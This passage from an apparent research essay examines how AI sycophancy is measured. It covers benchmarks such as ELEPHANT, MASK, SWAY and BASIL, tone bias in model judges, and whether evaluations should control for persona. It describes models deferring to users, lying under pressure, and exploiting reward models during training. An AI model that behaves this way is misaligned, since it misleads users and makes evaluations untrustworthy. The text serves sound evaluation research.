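The measure has an advantage over ELEPHANT's baseline because it compares a model with itself and doesn't assume that Reddit's verdicts are right. That assumption is doubtful, since participants in the experiment judged the asker not to be at fault 27% of the time even when the top comment and the sampled model both blamed the asker.

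The measure's main weakness is that opposite errors cancel out. A model that wrongly favoured the user in 30% of conflicts and wrongly favoured Person A in another 30% would score a perfect 0.5. The measure can also miss changes in severity. In one conflict, someone had called a friend's political opinion stupid. The model blamed that person outright when the conflict was told in the first person, but found them only slightly wrong and defended much of their position when it was told in the third person. The comparison counted these verdicts as the same. The user got the harsher reply here, but the measure could equally miss a model that is lenient towards users without fully clearing them.

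### Whether the verdict gets through

Supporters of ELEPHANT can respond that validation sometimes obscures a verdict. The most receptive reply that Isley and colleagues print in full is Llama 4 Scout's answer to someone who had reacted strongly to a woman collecting donations. It says that not wanting to donate was understandable, calls the reaction "a bit harsh", notes that the user had first declined politely, and eventually concludes that they "might have been a bit too mean". A user who wanted reassurance could easily find it there. Isley and colleagues agree that validation is inappropriate when it obscures an important conclusion.

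Their experiment can't show how often that happens, because participants read about strangers' conflicts and guessed which reply the stranger would listen to. Nobody who was in the wrong read a reply, reported its verdict or decided whether to apologise. Raters may also prefer kind wording for its own sake, as Zhao and Hawkins suspected when people chose models' softer feedback even though the goal was to inform.

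Some evidence suggests that kind criticism can still be effective. In the experiment with friendly and machine-like replies discussed earlier, a friendly tone didn't significantly weaken the effect of criticism. However, the friendly critic stated its verdict fairly clearly. A reply that spends three paragraphs on sympathy before reaching the verdict might be less effective.

ELEPHANT can give the same validation label to a reply that offers sympathy before a clear verdict and to one that offers sympathy instead of a verdict. Developers need to know which of these an assistant is doing, but they can't tell from the label alone.

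### What researchers and readers call sycophancy

Part of the dispute is over what "sycophancy" means. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours studied by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or subtly. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with a checkable claim, while only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for their work.

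They also surveyed 106 experts, who broadly agreed that siding with a user's position is sycophantic, even when a model does it through selective framing. Among behaviours aimed at the person, the experts reliably counted only open flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic. They didn't reliably count a deferential tone, softened feedback or avoidance of criticism. The survey therefore supports ELEPHANT's framing label fairly well but leaves its indirectness label in dispute. Myra Cheng and Lujain Ibrahim, who helped create ELEPHANT, also co-wrote the survey, so it is hard to dismiss as criticism from rival researchers.

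Experts in one survey were unsure whether softened feedback does harm. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that earlier classifications neglected emotional alignment altogether. If so, some experts may be unsure about these behaviours because the field has studied them so little.

Sycophancy benchmarks can rank the same model differently, and a company could truthfully advertise either result. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in when users dispute facts, and as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

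In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection. Sycophancy traditionally means insincere flattery intended to win someone's favour, yet none of the methods they reviewed measured whether people perceived the models' replies as sycophantic. They recommended that researchers who don't measure perception use a term such as "agreeableness bias".

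*The Social Sycophancy Scale* provides such a measure. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The resulting scale has eight statements in three groups. Uncritical agreement covers whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and failed to disagree or question assumptions. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please, and excitement covers enthusiasm about the conversation.

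People saw more empathy in chatbots that agreed uncritically, but such agreement had almost no correlation with how much they trusted the chatbot. They were judging other people's conversations, and someone receiving the flattery might notice it less.

The overall score depends heavily on tone because it averages eight ratings from 1 to 5, two of which measure excitement. A chatbot that disagreed with everything, flattered nobody and showed no enthusiasm would score 1. The same chatbot with maximum enthusiasm would score 2. That one-point difference is about as large as the gap in the third study between a chatbot told to flatter and agree and one told to challenge the user (3.94 against 2.92). Researchers who use the scale should therefore report the three groups separately.

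Human perception also can't replace a test of deference. The ratings of uncritical agreement don't record whether the user was right, so a chatbot that correctly confirms a sum can score high. And readers may miss sycophancy in a neutral voice, as the experiment on self-driving cars suggested. Asking people what seems sycophantic can show what annoys them, but it would probably miss an assistant that politely gives in to the user.

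### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

Honesty tests face a related problem because they have to separate lies from mistakes. In 2025, Richard Ren and colleagues introduced MASK, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used in their replication of the warmth study.

In the test, the researchers first put the model in a situation that encourages a false statement, such as acting as a sales assistant for a brand of decaf. They then ask about the same fact neutrally, in separate conversations and in several ways. If the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A pressured statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. The researchers measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

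| Neutral answer | Answer to a customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "It contains a little caffeine." | "It contains a little caffeine." | Honest and accurate |
| "It contains a little caffeine." | "It's completely caffeine-free." | Lie |
| "It's completely caffeine-free." | "It's completely caffeine-free." | Honest but inaccurate |
| "It contains a little caffeine." | "Our customers love how gentle it is!" | Evasive, but not a lie |

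Persona could affect the pressured answer, the neutral answer and the way a judge classifies them. The effect on the pressured answer is partly intentional, since many of the situations give the model a role. But this makes it hard to tell whether an added warm persona made the model less honest or just more willing to stay in character.

MASK measures honesty against the model's neutral answer. If warmth training leads a model to believe, or at least consistently repeat, that decaf has no caffeine, the model will give the same wrong answer in both conditions, and MASK will count it as a mistake. That classification is right, but a developer who looked only at the honesty score would miss the damage. If the developer instead set the persona with a prompt and removed it for the neutral questions, the same false statement would count as a lie.

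A model judge then has to determine what each free-form answer commits the speaker to. "There might be a trace, but most people think of it as caffeine-free" could count as true, false or evasive. This could give softer personas an advantage. Suppose that, of 100 answers given under pressure, 40 are lies, 35 are truthful and 25 are evasive. If the score is the share of answers that aren't lies, the model gets 60%. A persona that turned ten of the lies into pleasant evasions would raise the score to 70% without telling the customer anything more.

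In the results from Shi and colleagues, uniform warmth instead lowered all three models' scores, so any advantage from vagueness was too small to hide the decline. But the training changed both what the models said and how they said it, so the result can't show whether the judge responded to tone.

### Tone bias in model judges

Most of these tests use one language model to grade another. Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of three human annotators on 150 examples for each behaviour, and GPT-4o matched the majority at least 83% of the time. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o applies the instructions much as people do, but it doesn't show that the instructions separate courtesy from deference. If the instructions confuse the two, people who follow them would make the same mistake as the model.

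Isley and colleagues found a more specific fault when they asked a judge to explain its labels. One commenter blamed a man for calling his girlfriend dramatic when she said she felt unsafe. The judge labeled this validating because the comment took the girlfriend's fears seriously, although it gave the man no comfort. ELEPHANT's original labels contained the same error. Isley and colleagues fixed their own prompt by stating clearly who the user was, but don't report how common the error was.

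The ratings for the Social Sycophancy Scale suggest another problem. Three models rated all 838 conversations in the pool used for the second and third human studies. In each conversation, the chatbot was told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The table shows how many points higher each group of raters scored the flattering version.

| Raters | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
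|---|---|---|---|
| People, second study | 1.76 | 1.65 | 0.42 |
| People, third study | 1.19 | 1.27 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 2.55 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Claude | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.21 |
| Gemini | 2.24 | 1.97 | 1.85 |

The scale's creators conclude that models can replace human raters. That's true for telling the two chatbots apart. But people rated the chatbots only slightly differently on excitement, while the models rated them almost as far apart on excitement as on agreement. The models may have judged a chatbot to be sycophantic overall and then rated it higher on everything, including excitement.

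The comparison isn't exact, since people read only a small selection of the conversations and the models also received short examples of what each rating meant. Still, a judge with this tendency would be poorly suited to distinguishing a merely cheerful assistant from one that is giving in to the user, because its rating of one trait would depend on the other.

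## Whether evaluations should control for persona

Two assistants that make the same mistakes can get different sycophancy scores because the judge marks down the friendlier one. Researchers could try to correct this by controlling for persona, in one of two very different ways. They could turn the persona off before the model answers, or leave it on and rewrite the finished answers in one plain style before grading them.

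The difference matters because a persona can also change what the model says. If a warm persona leads the assistant to wrongly tell the coffee-cart owner that the figures work, the mistake remains after the rewriting and the judge can still catch it. If the researchers turn the persona off instead, they test an assistant that no customer uses, and the mistake may never appear.

### Remove style, leave it in, or report both

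The case for removing style is that it affects judges' scores when they should be grading content. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) introduces a benchmark that presents the same scientific ideas in different styles, and reports that style affects the scores model judges give them. Style also helps explain why model judges favour their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), another model rewrote two Llama models' answers in the same "attractive" style. The smaller model's self-preference score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and the larger one's from 3.3% to 1.4%.

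The counterargument is that users read the original answer, including its style. A warm answer may make the $300 monthly loss hard to notice among expressions of sympathy. A plain rewrite would probably make the loss prominent, and the judge would then approve an answer the owner never saw.

People who oppose controlling for style can also argue that the persona may cause the deference. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* raises the possibility that the qualities that make an AI feel warm also make it sycophantic. Klem and Peters point out that most researchers already test models through the API instead of the consumer websites, so a test that also removes the persona would be even further from what people use.

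But a developer can't use a single score for the whole answer to work out what to fix. The developer could improve the score by making the assistant curt, without correcting any wrong verdicts.

Evaluations can report agreement and flattery separately. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes separate ratings for the two in conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, and both ratings indicated sycophancy on average across 30 tasks. An assistant that flatters people while correcting them would score high on flattery and low on agreement.

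Reporting two scores lets a company advertise whichever looks better, unless it has to name its main measure before running the test. If one judge gives both ratings, its overall impression may affect both, as seemed to happen when model judges rated excitement. Reporting both scores is still the most useful of the three policies, but only if the researchers measure the verdict in a way that tone can't easily affect.

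### Two paths from persona to score

In a causal diagram, an assistant's persona can affect the judge's score along two paths. In the first, the persona affects the answer's verdict, which in turn affects the score. This is the effect that matters to users, since a warm persona may lead to more wrong verdicts. In the second, the persona affects the answer's tone, which affects the score only because the judge reacts to tone.

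The total effect of the persona on the score includes its effects through both the verdict and the judge's reaction to tone. A direct effect is what remains when researchers hold an intermediate step fixed. If they hold the verdict fixed, any remaining effect comes from the judge's reaction to tone, which is roughly what Isley and colleagues measured with their receptive rewrites.

When a developer compares two models and one has a warmer persona, that persona may well both sway the judge and change the model's verdicts. If it sways only the judge, it is a confounder that creates a difference in scores unrelated to the models' verdicts, so the developer should remove it. If it changes the verdicts, it is a cause of what users experience, and adjusting for it hides a real effect.

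Adjusting for a step between a cause and its outcome can bias the estimated effect, making it look smaller, larger or opposite to what it is. *Not always towards the null* explains this with a simulated study of education and breast cancer, in which smoking is a step between the two.

The same could happen with a warm persona. Suppose it increases errors by 16 percentage points because it validates users, but reduces them by 3 points because it writes longer answers, for a total increase of 13 points. If the effects simply add up, adjusting for length gives an increase of 16 points, while adjusting for validation gives a decrease of 3, as if warmth had made the assistant more accurate. A developer who wants to know what happens to users needs the total effect.

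### A judge that dislikes warmth

In an invented example with the same true gap, users state a false belief, and the assistant gives a wrong answer 18% of the time with a neutral persona and 31% with a warm one. The judge catches every wrong answer, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the correct neutral answers and 25% of the correct warm ones, perhaps because it misclassifies sympathy as agreement.

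| | Neutral | Warm | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 18.0% | 31.0% | 13.0 |
| Correct answers flagged by mistake | 4.1% | 17.3% | 13.2 |
| Error rate according to the judge | 22.1% | 48.3% | 26.2 |
| The same, after rewriting in one register | 22.1% | 34.5% | 12.4 |
| After rewriting and correcting for false flags | 18.0% | 31.0% | 13.0 |

The judge doubles the measured gap because its errors are more likely in some groups than in others. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification, which *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* distinguishes from errors that are equally likely in every group.

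Rewriting all the answers in a neutral register fixes most of the problem. If the judge then wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers from either persona, the gap is 12.4 points. It is slightly too small because the neutral persona gives more correct answers, so it has more that the judge can wrongly flag. A standard correction recovers the rest, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

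true error rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (share of errors caught − false-flag rate)

For the warm persona, this is (34.45 − 5) / (100 − 5), or 31%. Researchers could also skip the rewriting and correct each persona's original score with its own false-flag rate, which would require people to label a sample of answers from each persona.

Using one false-flag rate for both personas would make the comparison worse. If the researchers checked the judge on an equal mixture of correct warm and neutral answers, they would find an average false-flag rate of 15%. Correcting both scores with that figure would widen the gap from 26 points to 31.

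Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But a judge that graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's scored Gemma 12.7 points lower, and applying the same correction to both models' scores widened that gap to 33 points. Fiedler compared models, not personas, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

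Adding persona to a regression as a covariate is a different kind of mistake. Suppose an assistant's old release has the neutral persona, its new release has the warm one, and nothing else has changed. If the data include some answers from each release in both personas, the regression estimates how the releases would differ if they had the same persona. They wouldn't differ, so the adjusted gap is zero. The adjustment removes the judge's bias from the comparison, but it also removes the 13 extra wrong answers per 100 that users of the new release get.

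### Designs that keep the verdict and the tone apart

The judge should grade both the original answers and versions rewritten to keep the same content in a different tone. The difference in scores shows how much tone affects the judge's grading, so researchers don't mistake the judge's tone preferences for deference in the model.

Rewriting can introduce other changes, though. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during training. When they had a language model change the sentiment of a text, it also tended to fix typos and formatting, so comparing the rewrite with the original partly measured the effect of those fixes. They correct for this by rewriting twice. A researcher would have the model turn a warm answer into a neutral one, then turn that back into a warm one, and compare the scores of the two rewrites, which the model has tidied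 equally. This works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the score equally whatever the tone.

Crossing persona with user belief prevents a different error, mistaking general inaccuracy for sycophancy. Suppose researchers extend the invented example by asking the same questions without a stated belief.

| Wrong answers | No belief stated | False belief stated | Increase (points) |
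|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | 12% | 18% | 6 |
| Warm persona | 20% | 31% | 11 |

When the user states a false belief, the warm persona's error rate is 13 points higher. It is 8 points higher even when the user states no belief, so only 5 points reflect extra deference. Ibrahim and colleagues used this comparison in the warmth study to separate deference from general inaccuracy. Adding a condition in which the user's belief is true would also catch an assistant that has learned to contradict everyone.

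Researchers testing for sycophancy should vary the user's belief and keep the rest of the user's profile the same. Batzner and colleagues warn that tests which give the user a full identity, such as a 38-year-old doctoral student, may confuse sycophancy with personalisation. Personalisation can be appropriate, since a student and a retired accountant may need different explanations of the same sum.

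Blind verdict extraction keeps tone away from the grader. One program copies each answer's claims into a form, such as "Figures work: no. Monthly result: −$300. Certainty: firm." A second program grades the form without access to the answer or the persona. Medical researchers take similar care with interviewers. *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings* explains that interviewers may question people differently if they know who was exposed to a suspected cause. The first program is still exposed to the answer's tone, so researchers should check that it produces the same form for matched rewrites in different tones.

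Another option is to ask the model separately for a one-word verdict. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had blamed for a conflict. Replies that a judge labelled as endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. When replies were classified by the models' separate one-word verdicts, the difference was 15 characters and could have been due to chance. Length may have affected the judge's labels, or the models may have given different verdicts in their long replies than in their one-word ones. Researchers who rely on separate verdicts need to check that these match the verdicts in the full replies.

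A second judge is a weaker safeguard. Jain and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same 5,000 replies for sycophancy, and their scores correlated at 0.95. Yet both judges were about equally poor at identifying the kind of sycophancy from the text. If two judges share a bias against warm language, their scores will agree but be wrong.

Finally, evaluators should test each model with several personas of each kind. Asking one cheerful barista persona a thousand questions gives a precise estimate of that persona's error rate but provides little evidence about warm personas in general. If five warm personas had error rates between 20% and 42%, the developer would want to know what instructions the worst one was given.

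### Counterfactual measures: SWAY and BASIL

Researchers can also avoid grading the tone of an answer by measuring how the answer changes when the user's view does. Bhalla and Gligorić do this with SWAY, a score calculated from opposite nudges. After a Reddit post about sharing too many wedding photos, for example, the prompt says the user is certain either that the poster is in the wrong or that the poster is not. The model has to reply with a single word, so the reply has no tone to judge, and researchers don't need to know the right verdict to measure the change.

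The SWAY score depends heavily on the kind of question. For Mistral Large 3, the average effect was about threefold on Reddit conflicts but about 22-fold when the model had to pick the better of two answers. Two personas' scores are therefore comparable only if both come from the same questions.

A model could also get a perfect score of zero by ignoring the user or by always saying yes. Bhalla and Gligorić checked for this after showing models worked examples of how to resist a nudge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a mixture of answers (58.5% yes and 41.5% no) and responded to evidence the user supplied.

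SWAY's nudges contain no evidence, but real users' opinions often do. If the coffee-cart owner believes that a street is busy on Mondays, they may have stood there and counted people. A sensible adviser would take that into account. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate this from deference by asking for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion, with a named third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. They define the extra effect of the user as:

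user effect = ln[p₃ / (1 − p₃)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₂ is the model's probability after the third party's opinion, and p₃ is its probability after the user's. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the street is busy enough, 68% if someone called Anna believes it is, and 75% if the user does. Anna's opinion raises the log-odds by 0.35, and switching from Anna to the user raises them by another 0.34, so only about half of the total shift counts as deference to the user.

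Atwell and colleagues tested models on how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was culturally acceptable. These are some of the results from asking for each probability once.

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
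| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

An ordinary before-and-after test of GPT-4o mini would have measured a shift of 0.40 and counted all of it as sycophancy, even though most of it appeared when the opinion was someone else's. Llama's shift depended entirely on the opinion being the user's. An effect of 0.62 would raise a probability of 50% to about 65%.

The split is approximate. Atwell and colleagues note that mentioning a single outside opinion may hint at the user's own view, so some of the third party's effect could be deference too. Users may also know more about their situation than Anna does, in which case the model should give their opinion more weight.

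BASIL's other measure uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. The researchers ask the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. They calculate the updated probability from these answers and compare it with the one the model states. Deference to the user generally increased the error when the model had already moved too far in the user's direction, and usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. A persona could therefore make a model look more rational simply by making it more deferential.

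Neither study varied the assistant's persona, but researchers could run both measures with a warm persona and a neutral one. They would still need to examine full answers, because a one-word verdict or a percentage can't show whether a warm reply obscures its conclusion.

### Objections to controlling for persona

Rewriting an answer to change its tone can also change its content. A capable model asked to make a reply sound neutral may also correct its arithmetic. If it corrected one in ten of the warm persona's errors and none of the neutral persona's, the measured gap would be about 10 points instead of the true 13. Rewriting twice wouldn't solve this, because the change depends on the direction of the rewrite. Researchers would have to compare the claims in answers before and after rewriting, using a sample large enough to find rare changes.

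Hedges are harder, since no rule can safely neutralise them. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a prompt for removing signs of authorship from peer reviews, which tells a model to preserve the content but use "NO modal hedges". That may be acceptable for finding out who contributed an idea. In a test of an assistant, the same instruction would turn "decaf might contain a little caffeine" into "decaf contains a little caffeine". If a warm persona had made the assistant vaguer, the rewrite would remove the vagueness before the judge saw it. It is safer to leave hedges in, record the stated certainty separately, and accept that some difference in style will remain.

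Controlling for persona also multiplies the number of answers to collect and grade. Testing six models on 500 questions requires 3,000 answers. With four personas and three belief conditions, it requires 36,000, and grading each answer before and after rewriting means 72,000 judgements. Shah and colleagues had to classify 1,361,250 replies per model in their test of agreeable personas, and they used keywords partly because human grading would have been too expensive.

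Human labels are the more serious expense. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Getting a confidence interval less than 10 points wide then takes about 200 human-labelled answers, however many answers the judge grades. Testing six models with four personas each would therefore take 4,800 labelled answers. A developer comparing two releases of its own assistant can probably afford the full design, but an organisation publicly ranking a hundred models probably can't. It could test a few personas on a subset of questions instead.

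The last objection applies when developers use the adjusted score to train a model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model to earn high scores from a reward model, then repeated the training with a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. The same training without the penalty caused neither change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the pressure to exploit the reward model moved from one feature to another.

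A penalty for warmth might have a similar result, such as a model that stops expressing sympathy and sounds more certain. This is a guess, because the experiment penalised length, not warmth, and the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy. An ordinary benchmark would be unlikely to reveal the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias, replaced it with another or gone too far, because the newly trained model will write different answers. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to show that the correction worked.

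Researchers can still adjust a score that they use only for measurement. But a developer who trains on the adjusted score has to test the resulting model again and measure traits that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different starting models.

### What to state when reporting results

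A report should identify the assistant precisely enough for someone else to test the same one. It should include the model version, the date, the full persona instructions, the reasoning setting, and whether the researchers used the consumer website or the API. If the researchers turned the persona off, they should say so prominently, because the result may not apply to the product.

An evaluation report should also specify which effect its main figure measures. "The warm persona gave 13 points more wrong answers" describes what users get, while "the judge scored warm answers 13 points worse with the verdict held fixed" describes the judge. The report should give the scores before and after any rewriting or correction, list verdict, certainty and tone separately, and show the results for each persona as well as the average. It should include how many rewrites the researchers checked and how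 many of those had changed the meaning.

Fiedler recommends reporting how often the judge recognises correct and incorrect answers, separately for each model, with confidence intervals and an explanation of what they cover. Evaluations should report the same for each persona. If the judge is much worse at grading one persona than another, or barely better than guessing, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and not picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.
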